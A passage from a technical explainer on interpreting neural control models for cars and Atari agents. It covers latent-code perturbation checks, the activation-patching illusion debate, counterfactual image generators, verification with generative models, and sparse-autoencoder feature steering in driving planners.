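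For the two coordinates, the investigator takes real codes with z₁ close to 0, raises z₁ by 0.1 and averages the change in the command. The next step does the same with real codes where z₁ is close to 0.1, and so on up to 2. The sum of the 20 averages is the effect of raising z₁ from 0 to 2. Every step is short, and every step starts from codes in which z₂ already has a suitable value. The three procedures give these effects:

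| Command | z₂ held at 0 | z₂ follows to 1.8 | Sum of 20 short steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3z₁ | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3z₂ | 0 | 5.4 | 0 |
| 3z₁ plus the extra term for large differences | 11 | 6 | about 6 |

Only the short steps avoid both the false effect of 5.4 and the extrapolated value of 11. But their result is an average over many images, so it may not hold for the passenger's street. The method also needs enough real codes near every value along the way, and a gap like the one between images with and without a van would interrupt it. If the other coordinates determine z₁ almost exactly, even a step of 0.1 is too long to keep the changed code close to real ones.

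### Pathways that only an intervention activates

An off-distribution change can produce exactly the output a researcher expects and still mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied this in activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal state on one input with values from a run on another input. Since the new values come from a real run, patching looks safer than adding an arbitrary δ.

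Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃.

Unit h₃ carries the signal from the input to the output. Unit h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit h₂ could affect the output but is dormant, because its value is 0 for every input.

Now let x be 1, and suppose we patch in values from a run with x = 5 along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The output changes because the patch activates h₂, which no real input does, while h₁ only determines the size of the step. This result could easily be mistaken for evidence that the direction carries the signal.

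Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with the right name, here Mary. They used optimisation to find a direction in one layer that seemed to encode which name came first. Patching along this direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. When they left out the part of the direction that can't influence the layer's output, the figure fell to 13.5%. Replacing the layer's entire state increased the preference by 8%.

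The researchers contrast this with a direction in the residual stream, the main channel that connects the model's layers. The corresponding three patches there removed 140.7%, 127.5% and 123.6% of the preference. A value above 100% means that the average preference switched to the wrong name. The effect barely depended on the ineffective part of the direction, so the researchers consider this direction genuine.

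Makelov and colleagues call the first result an interpretability illusion, but they acknowledge that the layer might instead contain two real signals that normally cancel out, and that the patch might disturb only one of them. They consider this less likely, partly because they could still find such directions after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They regard the GPT-2 patch as a failure to find anything, because it changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a task, so a shift of nearly 50% from one of them is still substantial. Wu and colleagues also argue that internal states normally vary in directions that later layers don't use. On this view, a direction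 that includes such variation reflects the network's geometry and is not an illusion.

Their most striking argument uses the copying network, where the unit h₃ carries the signal. If the test for an illusion is whether the effect survives without the ineffective part of the direction, then h₃ fails too. They calculate that removing this part lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8.

That figure depends on Wu and colleagues leaving the remaining part of the direction at less than unit length, which shortens the step. With a direction of unit length, as patching normally requires, the output reaches 5 and h₃ passes the test. But the combination of h₁ and h₂ passes too, because in a network with a single output the effective part of any direction lies along the same line. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Wu and colleagues are right to doubt it there, although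 their calculation isn't the best reason to do so.

The remaining disagreement is largely about whether the method should explain what the network can do or why the car acted as it did. If only an intervention can activate a pathway, finding it reveals something real about what the network can do. But that pathway can't explain why the car turned left on an ordinary drive, because it was inactive at the time.

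Makelov and colleagues recommend intervening at bottlenecks, where all the information has to pass through. The latent code is a bottleneck for the current image, so an investigator who perturbs it is less likely to be changing an unused copy of a signal that travels by another route. A recurrent controller also uses information from earlier images, which doesn't pass through the current code. Dormant directions are still possible, though. The difference between z₁ and z₂ in the earlier example is almost dormant, and so is an inactive coordinate if changing it would still change the controller's output.

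*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that a variety of common interventions share this problem of moving internal states away from their natural distribution. The paper calls the shift harmless for some claims but "pernicious" when it activates hidden pathways, and proposes an additional loss that keeps the altered states closer to natural ones. So far the loss works only in simple settings, and the paper offers no general way to recognise the harmful cases. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains part of the difficulty. Nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason, so researchers have no correct answers for testing a detection method.

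### Four checks on a changed code

No single check is conclusive, but four that are easy to run detect different problems. The most direct is to encode many recorded images and measure the distance from the changed code to the nearest real codes. Images from other drives provide a baseline. If 99% of their codes have a neighbour within 3 units and the changed code has none within 6, the recordings give little support to the controller's output for that code. This check detects when a code falls in the gap between images with and without a van, which the Mahalanobis distance misses.

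However, the nearest-code check can miss a broken correlation when the code has many coordinates. Two random codes with 32 independent standard normal coordinates are typically about √64 = 8 units apart. Moving one coordinate by 2 increases that distance to about √68, or 8.2, and such a small increase is hard to notice. A more sensitive check is to predict the coordinate from the other 31 and compare its new value with the prediction.

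A short distance also doesn't guarantee that the controller works in its usual way. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a patch can activate a dormant pathway without exceeding the scale of natural states, because a patch along one direction is never longer than the difference between the two real states used to compute it. In the copying network, the patch has length 2.8, while the real states for inputs 1 and 5 are 5.7 apart.

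For the second check, the investigator decodes the changed code and encodes the resulting picture again. Suppose (2, 0) comes back as (1.1, 0.9). Evidently, either the decoder did not render the requested combination or the encoder did not recover it from the picture. The same round trip with the unchanged code shows how much information the VAE loses anyway. This check has two weaknesses. Because the encoder and decoder were trained together, the code may survive the round trip even when the picture shows an impossible street. The controller may also use parts of the code that don't affect the decoded picture.

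Checking outputs against an independent standard can reveal impossible ones. Mammen and colleagues tested whether generated manoeuvres stayed within limits for tyre friction, sideways acceleration and sideways jerk (how quickly that acceleration changes). They compared the results with recorded manoeuvres, because human drivers exceed these limits too. For five of the six manoeuvre types, the share within the limits differed from the recordings by about 5 percentage points or less. For vehicles cutting across several lanes to the left, the share was 84.3% in the recordings and 74.5% in the generated manoeuvres, even though the usual measures of output quality had looked good. Street images don't have such simple limits, but an investigator could check whether lanes have a plausible width or whether vehicles rest on the road surface.

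To plot a response curve, which needs no decoder, the investigator repeats the perturbation with several step sizes and looks for sudden changes. With steps of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 from (0, 0), the command 3z₁ changes by 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6. With the extra term, the controller's command changes by 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 11, and the jump at the end is a reason to distrust the last result. But a sharp bend can also be genuine, since a controller may need to react to a van only when the van is close. A straight line can also be misleading, as in the copying network, where the output rises in a straight line along the direction that activates the dormant unit.

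Comparing several controllers makes the curve more informative. In simulations by Hooker and Mentch, the curves varied more from one neural network to the next when inputs were correlated. An investigator could train several 19-neuron controllers on codes from the same frozen encoder and compare their commands. If the controllers agree on real codes but disagree on the changed one, the recordings don't determine the command for that code. Agreement on the changed code is weaker evidence, because networks of the same design may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

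Comparing matched real images comes closest to answering the passenger's question. The investigator looks for pairs of recordings that differ in the named factor and little else, such as the same bend with and without a parked van, and runs the whole control model on both. If perturbing coordinate 7 predicts a change of −0.010 but the average change across the pairs is close to 0, either the perturbed code was unrealistic or the coordinate's name is wrong. All the images are real, so the comparison between them doesn't involve extrapolating to an artificial code.

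Good pairs are rarest when two coordinates are strongly correlated, which is also when they would be most useful. If z₁ and z₂ have a correlation of 0.9, only about one in 850 pairs with equal z₂ differs by 2 or more in z₁, and the other 30 coordinates have to match as well. The pairs will also differ in light, traffic and the car's position in its lane. Averaging over many pairs removes differences that vary at random, but not those that always accompany the change being studied, such as a van's shadow on a sunny day. With a recurrent controller, the preceding frames have to match too. A generated image could fill in for the missing half of a pair, but it would introduce errors of its own.

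### When the road itself is unfamiliar

All these checks concern a shift that the investigator causes by changing an ordinary image's code into an unusual one. A model trained on summer roads and then used in snow has a different problem, because the image is unfamiliar before anyone changes the code. The encoder still outputs 32 means and spreads, which may look normal. It might give a roadside snowbank the same code as a parked van.

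The changed code would then be close to real codes, and the perturbation would correctly show that the controller steers away when coordinate 7 rises. But the explanation "the car steered left because of the van" would still be false, since there is no van. The coordinate was named using summer images, and the name no longer describes what it represents.

Decoding the unchanged code and comparing the result with the camera image may reveal the mistake, for example if the decoded image shows a van where the camera image shows snow. A large reconstruction error is a warning sign, but a small error doesn't rule out mistakes about small objects, which hardly affect it.

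Bairouk and colleagues hope that high impact scores will help identify situations missing from the training data, but they can also come from steps that are too long. Checking first how far the unchanged code lies from the codes of the training images helps separate these causes. If the unchanged code is already far away, the scene is probably unlike the encoder's training images, and a shorter step won't help. If only the changed code is far away, the investigator should shorten the step and measure again.

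## Perturbing an image generator outside the control model

In arrangement (b), the investigator finds a generator code w whose picture resembles the camera image, changes that code, and compares the unaltered control model's commands for the pictures generated before and after the change. The investigator can move the code a fixed step along one coordinate or search for a picture that leads to a different command.

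When the step in the generator's latent code is fixed, the investigator only has to run the control model, so its design doesn't matter. A passenger can compare the original and altered images, whereas a change in an unlabeled coordinate would mean nothing to them. But if the generator smears a lane marking while moving a van, the control model reacts to both changes.

A search looks for the smallest change that would have led to another command. For the car that steered left, it might look for the nearest code whose picture makes the network drive straight on. One way to write this is to choose the new code w′ that minimises

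‖w′ − w‖² + λ × (f(G(w′)) − target)²,

where G is the generator, f is the control model and λ sets how much reaching the target command matters compared with staying close to the original code. Gradient descent then adjusts w′ in small steps, which requires access to the gradients of both networks or a large number of trial runs.

A search is more likely than a fixed step to exploit the generator's errors. Suppose that increasing coordinate 1 by one unit brings the van closer and changes the steering by 3 degrees, while increasing coordinate 2 by one unit adds a faint texture to the road that no camera would record and changes the steering by 4 degrees. If the steering responds linearly to both, the smallest change that turns the wheels by 1 degree moves the coordinates by 0.12 and 0.16. The van accounts for 0.36 degrees and the texture for 0.64. Each coordinate's share is proportional to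 the square of its slope, so the search favors whatever affects the control model most, whether or not it exists on real roads.

### A flawed Atari agent

Olson, Khanna and colleagues developed an early method of this kind for agents that play Atari games and described it in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. Their agent reduces the game frames to 256 numbers, and its last layer turns them into a probability for each action.

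The generator draws a frame from the agent's action probabilities and 16 numbers that an encoder computes from the original frame. During training, another network learns to predict the action probabilities from these numbers, while the encoder learns to make that prediction as hard as possible. The numbers therefore mostly describe parts of the scene that don't reveal the action, so the generator needs the action probabilities to draw the rest.

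To create a counterfactual image, the method converts the agent's 256 numbers into 128 numbers with an additional autoencoder. Gradient descent then changes the 128 numbers until the agent's last layer gives the chosen action the highest probability. The generator produces a frame from the new action probabilities and the original 16 numbers.

This is a hybrid of arrangements (a) and (b), because the search changes a code derived from the agent's activations. The search never runs the agent on the finished picture. The last layer favours the new action when given the changed code, but the agent may not produce that code when it is run on the picture.

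Some of the pictures contain obvious errors. In the submarine game Seaquest, the generator drew two player submarines, although none of its training frames had more than one. Small objects needed special treatment, as the traffic light did in the driving VAE. The researchers made training ignore pixel errors of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255, so that tiny errors across thousands of background pixels wouldn't outweigh the error from a missing bullet.

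Olson and colleagues asked 30 people to rate Space Invaders frames from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, generated frames 4.00, and frames from a simplified generator 1.93. The difference between real and generated frames was not statistically significant, but with 30 raters and a gap of almost a full point, that is little evidence that the two look alike.

A second study tested whether counterfactual images help people find a flaw in an agent. The researchers trained a normal Space Invaders agent and one that couldn't see its own ship, and the two scored almost equally. Participants watched a video of each agent, then examined counterfactual images for ten frames per agent. Before seeing the images, 17 of 30 participants identified the flawed agent, and afterwards 27 did. The share who named the specific flaw rose from zero to 60%.

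Another 30 participants saw real frames instead. For each original frame, the researchers searched 25 million recorded frames for the most similar one in which the agent chose a different action, measuring similarity by the agent's internal code. The number who identified the flawed agent fell from 19 to 14, which could be chance. Real frames contain no generator errors, but even the nearest one often differed from the original in many ways, for example because the game had restarted.

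The improvement from 17 to 27 is large, but the task suited the method. The ship never moved in the flawed agent's counterfactual images, so participants only had to notice which object stayed still. The researchers had also trained that agent's generator with a different setting to make its changes easier to see, so the agent was not the only difference between the two sets of images. That setting might have helped people pick out the flawed agent, but it is less likely to explain why so many named the ship.

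### Recognising a strategy

In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) tested whether counterfactual images also help with harder tasks. Their method sorts recorded frames by the action the agent chose, then trains a generator to translate frames from one group to another, much as other networks turn pictures of horses into pictures of zebras. The generator receives a frame and a target action, so the investigator has no latent code to perturb. It is trained to produce pictures that look real, that a classifier assigns to the target action, and that the generator can translate back into the original frame.

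The classifier learns to imitate the agent from the recordings, so it may rely on features that accompany an action without causing it. To test whether the pictures change the agents' behaviour, Huber and colleagues ran the agents on them. The agents chose the target action in 46% to 70% of cases, depending on the agent, compared with only 17% to 28% with the method of Olson and colleagues.

The agents normally receive the four most recent frames, which show how objects move, but the test behind these figures gave them four copies of one generated frame. An agent might therefore choose a different action only because nothing appears to move. Running it on four copies of the original frame would show how often that happens.

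For the user study, the researchers trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One received the game's normal rewards and concentrated on eating blue ghosts, another received points only for eating power pills, and a third was rewarded for staying alive. Participants saw five frames per agent and had to pick the objects that mattered most to its strategy. The 81 people included in the analysis scored as follows, out of a possible 3:

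| Explanation shown | Participants | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0.80 |
| Images from the method of Olson and colleagues | 28 | 1.18 |
| Images from the method of Huber and colleagues | 23 | 1.65 |

The images improved understanding but made no significant difference when participants chose which agent should play for points or for survival. A correct choice also requires knowing which strategy works better in the game. Participants who saw the 2023 images were no more satisfied than those who saw none, and some complained about artefacts.

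A caption above each image named the action the agent would supposedly take. On test frames, the new images produced the target action 46% to 59% of the time for these three agents, so roughly half of the captions may have been wrong. People can apparently learn what information an agent uses from images that often fail to change its action. The user study therefore supports using the images to teach people about an agent, but it doesn't show that any individual explanation is correct.

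*Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues, 2022) uses a different kind of stand-in for the agent, a VAE trained both to reconstruct the agent's observations and to predict outcomes such as expected reward or the agent's estimate of risk. The method then moves the latent code until the predicted outcome changes. It can follow the predictor's gradient, or move in a straight line towards the code of a real scene with the desired outcome and stop as soon as the prediction changes enough.

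They also nudged the changed codes towards ones that survive the re-encoding test described earlier. In a scenario from the strategy game StarCraft II, they counted how many of the scenes generated for 600 queries were anomalous, for example because they contained half-drawn units. For the straight-line method, the counts were:

| Training of the latent code | With the nudge | Without it |
|---|---|---|
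| Observations and outcomes together | 4 | 20 |
| Observations only | 69 | 150 |

Training on both together clearly helped. Some of the nudge's benefit follows from how anomalies are counted, because the nudge lowers the re-encoding error used to detect them. With the gradient method, the nudge made almost no difference (46 against 48).

Yeh and colleagues counted a counterfactual as successful when their own predictor output the desired outcome. They didn't run the agent on the generated scenes, so the gradient method's 97% success rate shows how easily it can change the prediction, but little about the agent.

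### Driving scenes

*SAFE-RL* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2024) uses the agent's responses to train the generator. The agents drive on a simulated highway and a roundabout, seeing the scene from above as coloured boxes on a road. They choose among five actions, such as changing lane or slowing down. The generator receives four consecutive frames, a target action and a saliency map. Training penalises the generator if the agent doesn't favour the target action when shown the new frames. Another penalty discourages changes to pixels that the saliency map marks as unimportant.

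In one example, an agent had chosen to accelerate. The generator surrounded the car with other vehicles to make the agent slow down, and blocked the lanes ahead and to the right to make it move left. Both are sensible reasons to change the action. The method of Huber and colleagues sometimes produced vehicles beside the road instead.

On the highway, the new frames led to the target action in at least 98.9% of cases for all three agents, compared with 74% to 78% for the method of Huber and colleagues. The success rate fell to 60% for one agent on the roundabout, and to between 39% and 57% in Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. Even on the highway, the generator altered 49% to 58% of the pixels, which is fewer than the other methods altered but far more than the few boxes a person would notice.

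The saliency map reduces unnecessary changes. In a test with one agent, the penalty for altering unimportant pixels cut the share of changed pixels from 78% to 55%. But because the counterfactual depends on the map, it can't serve as an independent check on it. If the agent relies on a distant vehicle that the map misses, the penalty discourages the generator from changing that vehicle, and the explanation will probably miss it too.

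Success rates are hard to compare between studies. For the method of Olson and colleagues in Space Invaders, Huber and colleagues measured 17% to 18%, while Samadi and colleagues measured 71% to 100% with different agents. A high rate also doesn't guarantee useful explanations. In the cases with 100%, the method produced the same scenes repeatedly, regardless of the original frame. These scenes changed the agent's action but didn't explain its decision in the original frame.

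The four methods differ in what decides that the action has changed:

| Method | What it changes | What decides that the action has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | A code derived from the agent's activations | The agent's last layer, which reads the changed code |
| Huber and colleagues | The frame | A classifier that imitates the agent |
| Yeh and colleagues | The code of a VAE | A predictor trained with the VAE |
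| Samadi and colleagues | Four frames, guided by a saliency map | The agent, which sees the new frames |

Only the method in the last row tests the path from the picture to the action during training. With the others, the investigator has to run the agent on the finished picture before using that picture as an explanation.

Street photographs require generators that can handle much more detail. STEEX keeps a scene's layout, so it might reveal that a control model reacts to a wet road, but it cannot reveal a reaction to the position of a van. OCTET could reveal both because, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*, it uses gradients to adjust the positions of objects. In both cases, the generator's design limits which explanations the search can find. A search that can only change the road's appearance will return an image with an altered road, even if the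 van was the main reason for the turn.

*SAFE* (2023), a forerunner of SAFE-RL that explains decisions to stop or go, criticises both systems for letting a user choose which features to change. The result may then lie far from the point where the decision flips, so it doesn't show the smallest change that would flip it. Choosing the van in advance lets the passenger test a specific suspicion, while an open search may find a smaller change that the passenger never thought of, or one that exists only in generated pictures.

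### Proofs over generated pictures

A perturbation tests individual codes. Because a generator followed by a control model forms a single network with few inputs, verification software can instead compute limits on the command for every code in a region. Such a proof has the form

for every code w in W, f(G(w)) lies in A,

where W is the region of codes and A is the set of acceptable commands.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied this to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera on its wing. The network receives greyscale images of 8 × 16 pixels, reduced from colour images of 200 × 360. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists this reduction among the simplifications that made the verification manageable.

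The generator was a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which learns to draw pictures that another network can't distinguish from real ones. It had four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two latent numbers between −1 and 1 for other variation, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. The proof proceeds as follows:

1. Divide all positions and headings into small cells.
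2. For each cell, compute the smallest and largest steering angle over every state in the cell and every value of the latent numbers.
3. Use the equations of motion to find all the cells the aircraft might reach next.
4. Repeat this, and check whether any sequence of cells leads off the runway.

Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and approaches its centre within a few seconds, provided that the generator can produce every image the aircraft receives. Their proof covers the closed loop, unlike the open-loop measurements described earlier.

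The generator has four inputs, so its images form at most a four-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional pixel space, and almost any camera image lies at least slightly off that surface. The training images also came from one 200-metre stretch of runway in a flight simulator. The proof doesn't cover camera images that show a skid mark that the generator can't draw.

To measure how much is missing, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce for the same position and heading. Short distances are reassuring, but they don't by themselves extend the proof to camera images. Suppose a camera image lies 0.5 units from the nearest generated image, and the steering angle can change by at most 4 degrees per unit of distance. The steering commands for the two images then differ by at most 2 degrees, and the investigator could widen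 every range in step 2 by that amount. But establishing the 4-degree limit for all nearby camera images brings back the high-dimensional problem the generator was meant to avoid.

In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) used a VAE with eight latent coordinates. They collected greyscale images of 80 × 64 pixels in a driving simulator and reduced them to little more than lane markings. They then built a region of codes for each range of steering commands. For example, one region enclosed codes that belong to left turns, and the software checked whether every image decoded from it makes the controller steer left. Two controllers passed all five tests on ordinary images, and each test took less than a second.

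Repeat tests used new VAEs trained on images that included brighter, darker or blurred versions. One controller then failed the test for moderate turns to one side, even when brightness varied by no more than 20%. The other passed every test with blur but failed two of five when brightness varied by up to 50%. These failures might reveal a weakness in the controllers, but the new VAEs also changed the latent regions. A region that encloses scattered codes can include the gaps between them, where the decoder may draw a road that doesn't exist.

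The link to camera images also calls for caution, because it assumes that replacing an image with its reconstruction hardly changes the command. Parameshwaran and Wang aim for a difference of about 1%, which they can measure on recorded images but not on images the car has yet to see. Another reason for caution is that one formula in the paper groups the images by the controller's own output, while other passages describe labels from the simulator's autopilot. If the formula is accurate, a controller that wrongly steers left in some right-hand bends could still pass, because those bends could be counted as left turns.

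Another difficulty is that a GAN's latent numbers usually have no physical meaning, so an engineer can't tell which weather or lighting a proof for all values between −1 and 1 covers. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) addresses this by training a generator on simulated images with recorded conditions. Each latent number then stands for a physical quantity, such as the lighting, with a known range.

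Akinwande and colleagues also improved the verification itself. In an emergency braking test with an existing GAN, their procedure resolved every starting state, whereas the best earlier tool had left 38% unresolved. With colour images and their own generator, it resolved over 80%. These figures include cells in which the procedure found a simulated run that ends in an unsafe state, so a resolved cell isn't necessarily safe. They acknowledge that the guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the generator is faithful. Naming the conditions clarifies what the proof is supposed to cover, but the generator can still produce incorrect images for those conditions.

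Because generated images differ from real ones, a proof of safety may not cover dangerous camera images that the generator can't produce, and a failure may occur only in an image that no camera would record.

### The van or the smear

Suppose an investigator brings the van closer by changing the generator's latent code, and the control model's command changes from −0.002 to −0.012. The model may have reacted to the van, to a lane marking smeared by the same edit, or to both. Several tests help separate these possibilities, and most need only a few more runs.

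The first step is to compare the control model's command for the camera image with its command for the generator's unperturbed copy. If the camera image gives −0.009 and the copy gives −0.002, copying alone has changed the command by 0.007. The measured effect of −0.010 may be correct for the copy, but the copy no longer reproduces the turn that the passenger asked about.

Next, the investigator can swap parts between the two pictures. Pasting only the van's pixels from the changed picture into the unchanged one might give a command of −0.004, and pasting everything except the van's pixels might give −0.010. The van's pixels then account for a change of −0.002 and the rest of the picture for −0.008, so "the car reacted to the van" is mostly wrong. The investigator needs to choose the boundary carefully, because the van's shadow is part of the van's appearance but lies outside its outline,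 and a visible seam may also affect the command.

To measure how strongly the model reacts to generated changes in general, the investigator makes perhaps 200 other changes to the code that alter the pixels by about the same amount but leave the van alone. If nearly all of these control changes shift the command by less than 0.002, an effect of −0.010 is unlikely to come from general sensitivity to the generator. The generator could still introduce an error only when the van moves, such as a smeared lane marking. Repeating the test with a second generator of a different design helps check for this, since it is less likely to smear the same marking.

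Placing the van at several measured distances also helps. A reaction to the van should normally weaken as the van gets further away. A reaction to a smear is less likely to depend on distance, although the smear may also grow with the size of the change. Matched recordings with and without a van remain the best check, where they exist.

If the faint smear turns out to have caused the change in steering, the result is still useful, because dirt on the lens may affect the control model in the same way. An engineer can test that with a real camera.

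## Perturbing sparse features in current driving and robot models

Most current driving and robot models have no short latent code to change. Their layers pass on vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries, and a single entry usually responds to several unrelated things. Recent studies therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each of these activation vectors as a few active entries from a dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a sparse feature, which an investigator can raise or set to zero, much like a VAE coordinate. The control model stays frozen while the sparse autoencoder trains, so the investigator studies the original network rather than a version rebuilt around a VAE.

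### From an activation to a few active features

Single entries respond to several things because a network can store more features than it has entries. Suppose an activation vector has two entries, and three features correspond to the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, the vector is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only the first is positive. When all three features are present at equal strength, they cancel to (0, 0) and can't be recovered. Two entries can therefore store three features only if the features rarely occur together, and sparse autoencoders rely on this condition.

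Gagvani and colleagues compute the features of a driving planner in four steps:

1. Subtract a typical activation from the activation vector, remove the average of the remaining entries, and scale the result to length 1. This gives x̃.
2. Multiply x̃ by a learned matrix, which gives one number per feature.
3. Keep the k largest numbers and set the rest to 0, along with any negative numbers among those kept. This gives the code z.
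4. Multiply z by a second learned matrix to reconstruct x̃.

In symbols, with ReLU for the function that replaces negative numbers with 0,

z = ReLU(TopK(W₁x̃)) and x̂ = W₂z.

Training reduces the difference between x̂ and x̃. A feature that stays at 0 for 500 consecutive training steps counts as dead, and an extra term in the loss trains dead features on the remaining error.

Under the top-k rule, a feature can fall to zero only because another feature rises. With k = 2 and the values 2.0, 1.4, 0.9 and −1.1, the code is (2.0, 1.4, 0, 0). If a change in the image raises the last value to 1.6, the code becomes (2.0, 0, 0, 1.6). The second feature is now 0 in the code, although its value before selection is still 1.4. An investigator who compares only the codes could wrongly conclude that the change removed whatever the second feature represents.

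To amplify feature i, the investigator replaces zᵢ with

zᵢ + αsᵢ,

where sᵢ is a typical spread of the feature and α sets the strength. To switch the feature off, the investigator sets zᵢ to 0. The second matrix then turns the changed code back into an activation vector, and the rest of the model runs on it. The baseline should be the command for the unchanged code after the same reconstruction. Otherwise the reconstruction error would count as part of the effect, as it would with an image generator.

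Zero has a clearer meaning for a sparse feature than for a VAE coordinate, because most sparse features are 0 on most images. Setting a feature to 0 therefore often changes nothing.

The dictionaries in the driving studies are larger than the 32 coordinates of the earlier VAE, but not much larger than the activations they describe. Gagvani and colleagues use 384 features for vectors with 384 entries. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, tried between 64 and 1,024 features and chose 256. For speed, acceleration and the route command, they found the single feature that correlated most closely with each. These correlations averaged 0.85 with 256 features and between 0.76 and 0.80 with 1,024, so the larger dictionaries seemed to spread this information over more features.

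Replacing the activations with their reconstruction can also lower the driving score, even when no feature is changed. The version with 256 features preserved 99.5% of the variance in the activations, but the score fell from 0.524 to 0.497. Another version preserved 98.1% and scored 0.418, while one that preserved 99.2% scored 0.552, higher than the original model. The preserved variance is therefore a poor guide to how well the model still drives.

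### Features that mix the image with speed and route

Gagvani and colleagues built a simple planner in which most of the relevant information passes through one vector. A frozen vision network turns the front camera image into 1,024 vectors, one per patch. A separate vector of 384 entries, the query, encodes the car's last four seconds of motion and the intended route (straight, left or right). Four transformer blocks then add information from the image patches to the query. The planner uses the updated query to generate 50 possible five-second trajectories, estimates the error of each and picks the one with the lowest estimate. On validation recordings, the chosen trajectory was on average 1.40 metres from the one the car took, compared with 1.48 to 1.50 metres for three earlier planners.

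The sparse autoencoder takes the final query as input and keeps at most 24 features active per image. Because the query initially contains speed and route, a feature may track those and depend very little on the camera image.

To measure this, the researchers ran each of 9,000 images with all three routes and with two motion histories, one for a stopped car and one for a car moving steadily at about 6 metres per second. They then divided the variance of the 54,000 resulting codes among the inputs:

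| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Route alone | 26.1% |
| Motion alone | 24.0% |
| Route and motion in combination | 16.9% |
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with route, motion or both | 18.5% |

"In combination" covers cases where the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose a feature is 1 when the light is red and the car is moving, and 0 otherwise. If half of the images show a red light, a third of the feature's variance is attributed to the image alone, a third to motion alone and a third to their combination. Calling it the "red light" feature would be wrong, because it is 0 for a car already waiting at the light.

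The image contributes to about a third of the total variance, so the features don't merely copy speed and route. But about two thirds doesn't depend on the image, which makes it risky to name a feature from the pictures that activate it most. For example, a feature whose top pictures all show junctions might respond to the "left" command rather than to the junctions.

The exact shares depend on the choice of inputs. Gagvani and colleagues weighted the three routes equally, but most real driving is straight ahead, so the route would probably account for a smaller share on an ordinary drive. Some input combinations are also unrealistic, such as a left-turn command on a road with no junction. A share of variance also doesn't measure influence on the trajectory, because the planner may rely on a feature that varies little.

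Gagvani and colleagues grouped features that tend to be active together and found four clusters of 64, 36, 34 and 27 features. Assigning each scene to its most active cluster recovered the intended route with 98.3% accuracy. But the route is one of the planner's inputs and goes directly into the vector that the features describe. The accuracies for the separate routes (99.8% for straight, 92.9% for left and 86.4% for right) also imply that between 78% and 89% of the scenes were straight, so always guessing "straight" would be right that often. The clusters show that the planner keeps the route command in an orderly form, but not that it recognises turns from the camera.

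### Image edits and their match with braking

Changing only the image is a better test of what the camera contributes. Gagvani and colleagues used a vision-language model to suggest at most one edit for each of 1,000 scenes. An image-editing model then produced 615 edited images. These included 193 with a light changed from green to red, 145 with an added pedestrian and 46 with an added stop sign. Speed and route stayed the same, so any difference in the features came from the image.

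Some of the edits worked as hoped. In one scene, replacing a green light with a red one strongly changed a few features, and the planned trajectory changed from driving on to stopping. The researchers also show edits that failed. The editor placed one stop sign oddly and deleted some parked cars, and it put a pedestrian on a pavement far from the car's path. One clearly visible stop sign barely shortened the trajectory.

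The researchers then amplified individual features and measured the change in braking. If the features that rise when a light turns red made the car stop, amplifying them should usually make it brake. But the sign of a feature's response to the edit matched the sign of its effect on braking in only 61% of cases, and the correlation between the two was 0.172. If an investigator picked ten features for their response to an edit, about four would probably affect braking in the opposite direction from the one the edit suggested.

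According to the abstract, steering single features produces "predictable, monotonic changes" in outputs such as braking. The strongest results support this in the sense that the output generally kept moving in the same direction as Gagvani and colleagues raised the steering strength α from 0 to 0.5, 1 and 2. For the best braking feature, the rank correlation between strength and braking averaged 0.94, and all 64 test scenes responded in the same direction. The largest step raised braking by 0.7 standard deviations. The best feature for sideways displacement was almost as regular, with a correlation of 0.95. The best curvature feature reached only 0.51, and 64% of its scenes responded consistently.

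These are the top features out of the 340 that were active at least once, so they aren't typical. Each feature's combined score is the size of its effect multiplied by the effect's regularity, consistency across scenes and specificity to one output. The best braking feature scores 0.48, but only 68 of the 340 features score above 0.1 for any output.

More importantly, a regular response to amplification doesn't mean that anyone could have predicted its direction from what the feature represents. An appendix to the paper compares each feature's effect with its natural association, meaning how strongly the feature's activity correlates with the output on unedited recordings. Across 270 features, the results for three outputs were:

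| Output | Same sign | Correlation between association and effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways displacement | 59.7% | 0.69 |
| Braking | 56.7% | 0.43 |
| Curvature | 40.3% | −0.29 |

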